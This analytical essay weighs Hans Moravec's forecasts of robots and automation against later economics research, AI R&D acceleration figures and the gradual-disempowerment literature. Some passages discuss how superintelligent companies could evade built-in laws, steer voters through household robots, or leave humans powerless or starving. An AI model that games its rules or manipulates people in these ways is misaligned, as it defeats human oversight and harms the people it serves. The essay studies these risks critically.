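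Robot vacuum cleaners arrived, but they did not start the spiral that Moravec had hoped for. His design in *Universal Robots* (1998), called Dustbot, had cameras on all sides and a 1,000 MIPS computer, and it built a three-dimensional map of the home. The Roomba, which the American company iRobot launched in 2002, had no cameras, no map and a tiny fraction of that computing power. It bounced off the furniture until it had covered most of the floor, and customers bought millions of this simpler machine. Vacuum cleaners with maps followed, but a mass-market model with an arm for picking up socks, from the Chinese company Roborock, appeared only in 2025. In October of that year, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not mastered.

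Reasoning systems came before capable robots, the reverse of the order Moravec expected. He had predicted that by about 2030 robot makers would buy "superb intellectual capabilities" from the AI industry and install them in machines that could already see, move and imagine. By December 2026 AI systems were doing a large share of the programming at leading AI companies, while household robots still had difficulty with housework. Moravec's paradox fits this order better than his timetable does. His landscape fits less well, because it placed social interaction on the highest peaks, yet machines could hold a conversation well before they could clear a table.

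He also misjudged which method would succeed. In *After Life* he wrote that neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nerve cells, were best at the simple kind of learning that slugs do, and he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. The systems that now reason and converse are neural networks that learned largely from text and acquired much of their common sense without a body. This also partly answers Hanson, because a network with more computing power can absorb more knowledge. Moravec had described an early example of such learning in 1998, a speech recognition program that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings.

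Companies also did not wait for cheap computers to develop AI. Moravec had argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human being when millions of real ones were available, but companies proved willing to spend far more. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. That is more than two doublings a year. Even in the 1990s, the computing that a given sum could buy doubled only once a year, so larger budgets and longer training runs had to make up the difference.

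The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that computing and the length of the tasks AI could complete had both been growing three- to fourfold a year. Moravec's rule described that period well. In 2024 and 2025 ability grew faster than computing, because companies also found training methods that achieved more with the same computing.

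Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lacked some animal or human skill, scientists would have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. Such a result would count against him, but the clumsiness of household robots does not yet show it, because affordable computers have only just reached his estimate of the brain's computing power. If Sandberg's estimate is closer to the truth, they are still a hundred times too weak.

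### AI's share of AI research

Moravec expected fourth-generation robots to design their own successors. Language models, which have no bodies, have begun to do part of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure overstates how much of the designing Claude does, because Claude may be carrying out a person's design when it writes code.

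In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, intended to show the public how far AI is building the next version of itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task, on this scale, when it completes most of it from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the measured work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

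The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic was therefore relying on its own product to assess that product's contribution. The rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage, if the models rated both months the same way.

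METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees to find out how much difference AI help makes. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. Taken at face value, these figures mean that without that help, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

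The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also published without most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the ground that it could help competitors. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Moravec's robots would also have to design bodies and the factories to build them.

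## Market competition and the displacement of human beings

Moravec expected competition to prevent people from keeping machines as tools once machines could do every job, including building more machines. He used the word "competition" for fully automated companies competing for customers, for robots and people competing for land, energy and raw materials, and for societies competing with one another. He thought societies that automated would outgrow those that refused. These pressures can conflict. Companies that depend on sales to people have to please them, but needing the land where those people live gives a company a reason to outbid them.

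### Competition for customers

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected robot companies to earn most of their income from human customers. Ordinary manufactured goods would be too cheap to bring in much profit, so companies would have to keep inventing things that nobody else sold, such as robotic playmates and personalised works of art. A company that misjudged human tastes would go bankrupt. Human preferences would decide which designs multiply, much as they do in dog breeding.

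A product can please people without doing them any good. Moravec thought companies would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and use small cues to steer their customers, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

In a service economy, people who entertain or look after others are paid by people who work in industries such as farming and manufacturing. Robots that take over the farms and factories do not buy these services, so money accumulates in the automated industries, and the price of basic goods collapses because so few people can buy them. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essentials that nobody can afford. He thought taxes or widely held shares could return the money to the public.

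Five years later, in *Robot*, he described a route to poverty in which the necessities of life become too expensive.

### The price squeeze

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted the passage from *Robot*. Bill Joy was then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Laid out as premises, Moravec's argument runs as follows:

1. A species that meets a superior competitor almost never survives.
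2. Robots will be superior to humans.
3. In a completely free market, robot industries will compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and will drive prices beyond human reach.
4. In such a market, therefore, robots will squeeze humans out of existence.

Moravec immediately added that no such market exists, because governments collect taxes, which they could use to support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". His conclusion describes what would happen without that protection.

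The claim about prices could be true even if the claim about species is false, and even if no robot attacks anyone or takes any interest in people. The price claim requires that some necessity of life be in nearly fixed supply, that machine industries keep finding profitable uses for more of it, and that people's incomes fail to keep up with its price.

Later writers describe the same mechanism. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek treats humans and intelligent machines as the same kind of economic agent. Both supply labour and use up scarce resources to keep going, such as food for humans and electricity for machines. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), solar panels and other machine infrastructure become more profitable than crops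 in one region after another, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years of the end of farming. The scenario assumes that humans have already lost all economic and political power.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Two parties gain from trade when each specialises in whatever it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any work a person can. A highly skilled worker who spends the day on an assembly line cannot also spend it teaching at a university, so some work remains for less skilled people. In an objection printed with the essay, a reader argues that if robots cost a twentieth as much as people, any company that refuses to use them will go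 out of business.

An example with invented numbers shows what the principle does and does not promise.

| | Solar panels cleaned in a day | Machines repaired in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 10 | 1 |

Suppose each repair earns $1. A robot could repair five machines in the tenth of a day it takes to clean ten panels, so its owner would pay a person up to $5 to clean them instead. The person could earn only $1 a day from repairs and would accept anything above that. If the owner and the person agree on $3, each is $2 better off. The person still has work even though the robot is better at both jobs.

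Now suppose that a day's food costs $2, but the land it grows on would earn $8 a day under solar panels that power more robots. The landowner will keep growing food only if it brings in at least $8. The person still has a job and still gains $2 a day by trading, but earns $3 and now needs $8 for food. Even $5, the most the robot's owner could sensibly pay, would not buy enough to eat.

More robots would push the wage lower. If they drove the price of a repair down to ten cents, the highest possible wage for a day's cleaning would fall to fifty cents. People could therefore find work, as the essay claims, but cheap robots would limit what it paid, which was the objection. Someone who owned the field wouldn't have this problem, since they could eat the crop or collect the $8.

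### Wages under full automation

Whether real wages would fall that far depends on how the whole economy responds to a flood of machine workers. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works from a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

Here *L* is human and machine labour combined, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land or anything else that investment cannot increase, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by *n*<sup>−*c*</sup>.

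If landowners receive a tenth of all income (*c* = 0.1), a thousandfold increase in workers and factories halves the wage. Technology that doubled everyone's output would restore it. Crowding on this scale therefore has a weak effect on wages compared with rapid technical progress, and Barnett himself thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives.

Barnett does not expect this to last, because progress has physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would, after 30,000 years, multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines continues to lower wages. In a purely human economy, wages stop falling at subsistence level, because hungry people die or have fewer children and labour becomes scarce again. Machines that cost less to keep running than a person remove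 that floor. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages below human subsistence within twenty years and a two in three chance within a hundred. These odds are his own judgement and do not come from the formula. He adds that people without an adequate wage could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

The economist Philip Trammell is less willing to predict a fall in wages. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) questions the common view that nobody will hire a person at a decent wage when a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Power companies will be able to charge a great deal for a kilowatt-hour that produces so much, so the person's wage need not fall. In Trammell's analysis, wages reliably fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people and a larger economy yields less output per worker, for instance because land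 is short. Wages rise if doubling every input doubles output and people still add a little that machines do not.

Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without a shortage of land. If technology for production by robots alone improves faster than the tools that people use, investors move their money out of those tools and into robots. People are left with little to work with, and their labor is worth much less, as a delivery driver's would be without a van.

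He considers crowding a weak force at present because natural resources earn a small share of today's income. That share could grow if machines used far more energy. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) suggest in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year. A thousandfold increase takes about 234 years at the lower rate and about 50 at the higher. To generate that much electricity, solar panels of today's efficiency would have to cover more than half of the Earth's land. Nobody knows whether growth of 15 percent could continue for fifty years, but if it did, machines would compete with farms for land well within a human lifetime.

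The most reassuring result is in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), which models an economy with AGI and ever more computing power. In the model, a worker's wage is limited by the cost of the computing that would replace them. Workers' share of income eventually falls towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of computers. Average wages still end up at least as high as before AGI, because total income grows so much.

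In the proof's thought experiment, a small group of workers moves into a zone without AGI, where they use the old methods and produce as much as they used to. If their work in the AGI economy were worth less than that, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize output, so their work in the AGI economy must be worth at least their old wage.

This no longer holds if anything besides work and computing is scarce. People who wanted to farm the old way would have to pay as much for land as the owner of a data centre would. Restrepo acknowledges the problem and replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That rise would protect humanity as a whole only if humans own the land, and it would not protect a person who owns none. If the supply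 of land is fixed, the model is compatible with Moravec's squeeze.

People might keep some essential work because, as Moravec himself observed, physical skills are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a ceiling on computing power to Restrepo's model. With this ceiling, people keep part of any essential physical job if replacing them all would take more computing than will ever exist. This condition is very hard to meet. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy could eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup> operations a second, compared with 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for a human brain. For a job that employed ten billion people, the condition would hold only if each replacement robot needed more than 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. A shortage of computing could therefore preserve such jobs for a time, but is unlikely to preserve them permanently.

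Average wages can also be a misleading guide to job losses. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that as an economy approaches full automation, total labour income can shrink while average income per remaining job holds steady or rises. A few well-paid therapists and musicians would keep the average high even if most people had no work.

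### Where the robots' money comes from

There is a gap between Moravec's two accounts of poverty. If a robot company sells only to people, it can pay no more for a field than people will pay for whatever it makes there. Rich customers might outbid poor ones, so a data centre that entertains the rich could replace a farm that feeds the poor. But the company cannot price all of humanity out of the market with money it gets from human customers. That could happen only if the machines or their owners spent money without regard to what people want to consume.

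Endless reinvestment would be enough to displace human beings. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which income from machines pays for further automation without any savings from human wages. Before that point, automation can undermine itself by reducing the wages from which workers save and invest. Breakaway does not determine who owns the machines. In the model, owners receive the income and save a fixed share of it, and they could spend the rest on food. They would be displaced too only if companies escape their control, or if owners who spend some of their income lose out to those who reinvest everything.

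In *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson, 2001), machines first help workers and later replace them, and wages fall. The population of intelligent machines then grows so quickly that each one consumes less too. Moravec's superior competitors therefore need not be rich, because a billion machines that each pay for a little electricity can together outbid a person who needs a field.

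*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes machine spending that benefits nobody. AI agents carry out huge numbers of transactions, such as high-frequency trades and automated lawsuits, that count towards measured output but use up resources people could have consumed. In one version of the model, the agents' demands grow until the economy abruptly collapses. In another, output grows fast enough to supply both the agents and much higher human consumption. Total output can rise steeply in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is happening.

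Automation does not necessarily raise land prices, even where land is scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, finds that the effect depends on how much people spend on automated goods. Suppose a household has $100, spends $40 on automated goods, and splits the rest equally between rent and everything else, so $30 goes to rent. If the price of automated goods halves and the household buys 50% more of them, it spends $30 on them and has $35 for rent. If it buys three times as many, it spends $60 on them and has $20 for rent. With a fixed supply of land, rents rise in the first case and fall in the second.

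In Song's basic model, making automated goods requires no land, so the model leaves out the use of land that worried Moravec. A person's share of the available land depends partly on how much land they own and partly on how much money they have left after buying automated goods. If households spend equal amounts on rent and on everything else, someone with an average plot and almost no other money can still afford about half the average amount of land.

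People who own land can still lose it. They may sell it to pay for something else, especially when machine companies offer far more than any farmer could. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) highlights Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's 2018 warning that AI could also leave humans too weak to defend the property rights that protect them from the market.

### The South American marsupials

Moravec supported his general claim about species with the example of South America, which was once an island populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. He wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals arrived from the north with slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems. They eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years.

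Moravec is right that northern mammals did better in the exchange, but most of the other details in his story are wrong. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only a tenth of those in North America have southern ancestors.

The exchange took millions of years. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* reports that the isthmus closed around three million years ago, but animals were crossing the water long before that. Ground sloths reached North America about nine million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon was in South America by about seven million years ago. The main waves of migration began about 2.7 million years ago.

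Many of the animals that disappeared were placentals, not marsupials, including South America's giant ground sloths and its native hoofed mammals, the nearest thing it had to deer. About a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in South America, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

The pouched "tigers" come closest to supporting Moravec. These were sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials, and one of them had sabre teeth like those of the northern cats. Placental carnivores arrived between nine and three million years ago, and sparassodonts died out faster over the same period. But the two groups may have competed little. In 2013 Francisco Prevosti, Analía Forasiepi and Natalia Zimicz compared their fossil records and found that sparassodonts were already in decline when the newcomers were still few. The first arrivals were raccoon relatives with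 a mixed diet, whereas sparassodonts ate mostly meat. Large cats and dogs appear in the record only after the large sparassodonts had gone. They concluded that northern predators had mostly filled ecological roles that were already vacant. A 2024 paper on the sabre-toothed species reached the conclusion in its title, *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species*.

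The fossil record cannot rule out competition, because it is uneven and a few early cats could have done damage without leaving any remains. In *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues (2015) found that the tropical and temperate parts of South America already had different mammals around the time the first immigrants arrived, so evidence from one region may not hold for the other. In 2020, Carrillo and other colleagues traced the lopsided result mainly to heavy extinction among South America's native mammals, which left fewer of them to spread north. Changes in climate and habitat may have caused many of those extinctions, and new predators or competitors may have caused others.

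Even a clear case of competition would prove little about robots, because biologists cannot easily tell which species is superior until they see which one survives. If survival is the only test of superiority, inferior competitors die out by definition, and nobody can use the rule to predict which species will die out.

Horses are a better parallel. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and lorries had become a cheaper way to do their work, so farmers stopped breeding them and used the land that had fed them for other things. Horses could still pull, and comparative advantage still applied to them, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The example shows that a market can drastically reduce a population of workers without anyone wishing them harm, but not what happens when the workers, like people and unlike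 horses, also own part of the economy and make its laws.

### Societies that refuse

People might respond to the danger of an unrestricted market by restricting it or by no longer building the machines. In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec asked whether all sane people would try to delay the intelligent machine era for as long as possible. He answered that rivalry made delay futile. A country that stopped alone would lose to its rivals, and the ideals behind its decision would then matter as little to the world as the opinions of religious cults.

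The argument does not establish that a society that falls behind will be eliminated. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 2 percent a year while the other automates and grows by 10 percent. After fifty years the cautious economy is 2.7 times its original size and the other is 117 times. The cautious country has lost most of its influence, but its people are richer than they were. They are in danger only if the larger country attacks them, or buys or seizes the resources they live on. The Amish refuse much modern technology, yet their numbers in North America double about every twenty years. They can do this because a powerful state that uses the technology protects their farms. A cautious country without such a protector could fare much worse, as China did when steam-powered British gunboats came up its rivers in the nineteenth century.

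Moravec's warning that a worldwide halt would leave humanity exposed to viruses and asteroids is also weak, because a ban on human-level machines would not stop anyone from tracking asteroids or making vaccines. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one during a century's delay is about one in a million. He did not discuss the more practical possibility that rivals might jointly restrain one technology while continuing with the rest.

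States have given up technologies several times. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. This was very close to the situation Moravec feared, since one superpower stopped and its rival cheated on a huge scale. Yet the United States did not succumb, because biological weapons did not decide the contest. Giving up a technology is fatal only if the technology gives a rival a decisive advantage.

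Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since they matter far more to a country's security. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Most countries instead signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. Many of the countries without them rely on an ally's weapons, and the countries that already had large arsenals kept them. The treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not end the rivalry among the countries that had them.

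The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out almost all use of a profitable technology, the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It barred members from trading in these gases with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join lost customers instead of gaining an advantage. Moravec took the rewards of competition as given, but this agreement changed them. It succeeded partly because affordable substitutes let people go on buying refrigerators.

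Intelligent machines would be harder to restrain than any of these. Biological weapons had doubtful military value and refrigerant gases had replacements, but cheap machine labour would be useful in nearly every industry, and a country that cheated would start to profit at once. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make advanced chips, but a better program running on existing chips would be much harder to detect. States have never jointly given up a general source of economic growth. Past cases show that rivals can restrain a technology together, but they give little reason to think it would be easy here.

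Rivalry could also weaken the protections Moravec relied on against high prices. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected that communities would drive robot companies away if they taxed them too heavily. Poorer countries could attract these companies with sites, raw materials and lower taxes, even without a trained population. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the argument that competition between states strongly affects how far they support human flourishing. A state that depends on skilled workers has a practical reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If it came to depend on automated industry instead, it would need another reason to do so, and tax competition from its neighbours would make the spending harder to fund.

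## Taxes, voters and built-in laws as protection for humans

Moravec expected governments to protect people from the price squeeze for a long time. *The Age of Robots* describes an arrangement in which only humans vote. They tax the robot companies, live on the money, and require every company to run on software that makes it want to obey the law.

### A pension from birth

Full automation would end wages, because companies could replace their workers with cheaper machines, but shareholders would keep receiving dividends until they sold their shares. Moravec compared the result to a feudal estate, with robots as the serfs, shareholders as the lords, and everyone else getting by on selling services to the rich. He did not think people with the vote and plenty of free time would tolerate this.

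Moravec thought the American Social Security system could bring about the change. It pays pensions mostly out of taxes on current workers' wages, and he expected it to need money from general taxation once the baby boomers retired. Taxes on robot companies could then cover more and more of the cost while the government lowered the pension age towards birth. He wrote that the payments could be called something else, but "pension" suited what he saw as the retirement of the "entire original-model human race".

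Tax is a robot company's biggest expense, and it funds the pensions that the company's customers spend. Suppose the companies together sell people $100 billion worth of goods a year. If taxes and dividends return $100 billion to the public, people can buy as much the next year, but if only $90 billion comes back, sales fall. The companies as a group therefore need the tax as long as they depend on human customers. Any single company, though, does better by avoiding the tax and selling to pensioners whom its competitors support, so someone has to enforce the tax.

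Moravec looked to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for an idea of life in retirement. These countries used oil money to pay foreigners to do much of the work, while citizens had free health care and education, and undemanding government jobs or welfare. Most citizens seemed content to him, and he thought only poorer neighbours endangered the countries' stability. Like the foreign workers, Moravec's robots would have no vote.

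### Albus's shares

James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, wanted every citizen to own part of the machines. As Moravec describes the plan, people would receive stock in trusts that owned automated industries, and most would live on the income. Albus had published a version by 1976, though Moravec dated the proposal to the early 1980s. In the 1976 version, a national mutual fund would borrow from the central bank, buy stock in industry and pay the public dividends. *Path to a Better World* (Albus, 2011) still had a chapter on the idea, under the name "Peoples' Capitalism".

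*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares giving everyone capital with taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income. The two policies can produce the same incomes after tax, but the basic income keeps up in the long run only if the government ties it to total capital income. Capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases in the basic income.

Suppose pensions start at 30 percent of the economy's output and grow by 2 percent a year while output grows by 10 percent. After thirty years each pensioner is about 80 percent better off, but pensions have fallen to about 3 percent of output. Pensioners might not complain until they had to compete with machine industries for something scarce, such as land. Dividends from a fixed share of all industry would have kept pace with output automatically.

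Shares have a different weakness in that people can sell them. Moravec wrote that those who squandered their birthright could work for others, but in his scenario robots do every job better and more cheaply. A trust could forbid sales, but its members would then have an income without much control over the companies. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), people own the robot companies only nominally in Moravec's second book.

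Public ownership has since become a political proposal. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the American public to own half of the major AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values the holding at $7 trillion and objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for national wealth funds. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Moravec seems to have been right that many voters would want a share of automated industry, although taking the stock from its owners would be much harder than finding support for the idea in a survey.

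### Laws inside the companies

Voters could punish a robot company with fines, restrictions or dissolution, if necessary using force bought from other companies. Moravec preferred to prevent offences by writing the law into the company's motives. He imagined that a company would think like a fourth-generation robot, with powerful planning programs that propose actions and predict the results, and much simpler programs that decide how desirable those results are. The law would go into the simpler programs. If the planner found a way to hide a billion dollars from the tax authorities, the simpler programs would attach a penalty to tax evasion that outweighed the gain, and the company would drop the idea even if nobody would find out.

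Moravec compared these rules to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, but he suggested building in perhaps the whole of corporate law, including human rights, with weights to settle conflicts. He expected companies to find "creative interpretations" at first, and people to adjust the rules until companies followed their intended spirit. But people can correct only the violations they recognise, and companies more intelligent than their human inspectors could produce many schemes too complicated for any inspector to understand.

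Some companies might still break their built-in laws through accident or malice. Moravec wanted "police" clauses that would make lawful companies suppress outlaws by refusing them services or, if that failed, by force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and split companies that grew too large. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first set. Human societies also use police to deal with people who break the law, and this works as long as most people obey it.

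Having companies police each other might not work if they think alike. If ten companies out of a thousand go rogue because of separate faults, 990 lawful companies remain to stop them. But if all thousand use the same planning software and it has a serious flaw, there may be no lawful companies left to act. Splitting a large company does not solve this, since both halves inherit its software. The antitrust and police clauses also conflict, because antitrust law stops companies from acting together while police duties require them to. Somebody therefore has to decide when joint force is legitimate.

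Moravec wanted to restrict people as well, because someone who replaced their body and brain with robotic parts could become very dangerous without being subject to corporate law. He proposed letting people on Earth improve their health, lifespan and intelligence within broad human limits, but barring companies from selling them greater powers. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to leave Earth and give up police protection, their pension and their vote. In return, they would receive enough money to start a homestead in space. Moravec added that voters might let one copy of an emigrant remain, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

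These limits would protect people from one another but would keep the voters at roughly human intelligence while the companies became far more intelligent. Moravec also expected the built-in laws to lose importance among companies cut off in space.

### Voters whom companies can steer

In 1995, Moravec agreed with Platt that the system "is unstable" and hoped that careful design would compensate. But the design is never finished, because voters have to keep correcting the laws as companies change, and these voters are also the customers whom the companies learn to steer. Moravec treated this steering as part of selling and did not discuss how it would affect elections.

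The household robots Moravec described to Platt would have an especially good opportunity to influence how their owners vote. A fourth-generation robot would explain to its owner why they shouldn't do something they wanted to do, "because it loves you". If the owner asked it how to vote on corporate taxes, the advice would come from a machine designed by a company that pays them.

Voters could outlaw political persuasion by companies, but a company could still truthfully warn a community that it would move if taxes rose. Moravec expected large countries to lose importance as people formed small communities that set their own taxes, while companies operated worldwide. Suppose ten such communities each host companies earning $10 billion and tax them at 50 percent, so each collects $5 billion. One cuts its rate to 40 percent, attracts half of all industry, and collects $20 billion. Once the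 others match its rate and the companies spread out again, every community collects $4 billion, and any of them could gain by cutting its rate further.

Moravec compared communities that taxed too heavily to tribes that overburdened their ecology, and thought these communities would learn "modesty of expectation". But an ecology limits how much food a tribe can take, whereas the limit in tax competition depends on what other communities will accept. That limit could fall below what people need to live, even when industry produces plenty.

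### Collecting the tax

A company can avoid tax without moving a factory by transferring patents or software to a branch in a low-tax country and paying that branch for their use, so that its profits appear there. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research by Faivre and Cen, who recommend taxing a company's activity instead, or its profits beyond what it needs to stay in business.

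Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide corporate tax whose rate rises with profitability. It would build on a 2021 agreement among more than 130 countries that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent. That agreement shows that governments can limit tax competition, but a powerful country with profitable companies can weaken such an agreement even after joining it. In 2025, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main enforcement rules.

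Governments could also tax what people buy. A company cannot escape a sales tax by moving its factory if it still sells to the same customers. But people who live entirely on pensions would be paying for part of their own income. The tax would reach wealthy owners when they spent their dividends but miss profits that companies reinvested in more machines.

A tax on AI services alone may eventually raise little money. In the long-run model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, almost all the income that AI services once earned can shift to scarce hardware or scarce human skills. A tax on all company profits, as Moravec proposed, would still reach the income from hardware.

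The economist Anton Korinek and his colleague Lee Lockwood expect the main tax burden to shift away from labour. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they suggest that governments may eventually want to tax the resources that AGI systems accumulate. They treat taxing autonomous AGI as a harvesting problem in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), and find that the best rate depends on how much people value the future.

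Suppose a machine industry worth $100 billion grows by 10 percent a year. If people take $10 billion every year, the industry stays the same size. If they take 5 percent of its value each year, they get only $5 billion at first, but the industry doubles in about fourteen years, when the tax reaches $10 billion a year and keeps rising. Patient voters would choose the lower tax. But they would then rely on a much larger industry to keep paying, so the best rate depends on whether they can still enforce the tax.

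*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests different taxes in a model that includes tax avoidance and investors moving their money abroad. It measures wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Taxes on wealth reduce the coefficient from about 0.63 to 0.15, whereas an income tax that pays for a basic income barely changes it. Whoever owns the companies, a state that promises everyone an income but collects too little tax runs up debts that grow faster than the economy. Moravec's pension could therefore give everyone an income, if the tax was high enough, and still leave most wealth with a few owners who had the means to campaign against it.

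### States that do not need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that the vote would protect people for long. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The paper warns that the importance of this need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Under Moravec's arrangement, people would still vote, but institutions would mostly stop needing them.

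A government that relies on taxes from wages has a practical reason to educate people and keep them healthy, because they then earn more. It loses much of that reason if machines produce most of its revenue. Human police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent. Politicians might depend on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain what existing laws mean. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what governments did, even if no machine seized power.

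Kulveit and colleagues also argue that redistribution could make people more vulnerable. A state depends on the citizens who fund it, but this reverses when they live on what it distributes, and the state can then use their dependence against them. The argument applies to Moravec's pension, which protects people from the market by making them depend on the state for nearly all their income.

Oil states offer some evidence. Moravec chose the Gulf monarchies as an example because their rulers shared the wealth, while Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as governments with less need to listen to their citizens. Both points can be true, as in Kuwait, where the emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but citizens kept their generous welfare. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing AI by the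 amount of text it processes, exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Its advice to pass the tax laws before governments lose their reason to care about citizens is more convincing. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil and has kept it since, but Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their example does not show what would happen if the state stopped needing them.

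Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose power to machines merely because people stopped earning wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if machines receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines earn substantial wages, people can tax them at more than half. Competition does not force anyone to give machines property, since an owner can let an AI invest money without supervising it. Davidson therefore expects power to pass to a few humans, who could have truthful AI advisers to warn them of danger and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if AI systems reliably serve human interests, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not serve those interests.

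This is a good objection to the claim that every human would lose power. It offers little reassurance about Moravec's pensioners, because their income would depend on whoever controlled the machines. Ownership also offers limited protection, since it depends on a state that enforces property rights. In a fully automated economy, people who lost their shares or pension could no longer fall back on paid work.

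Davidson adds that a gradual loss of power gives people time to notice and respond. The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He criticises such scenarios for including only the feedback that makes things worse and leaving out organised resistance and conflict, which could slow or reverse the slide. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. Moravec also assumed that people would act, by voting themselves an income from the machines. They would have the most leverage early, while a strike could still stop a factory.

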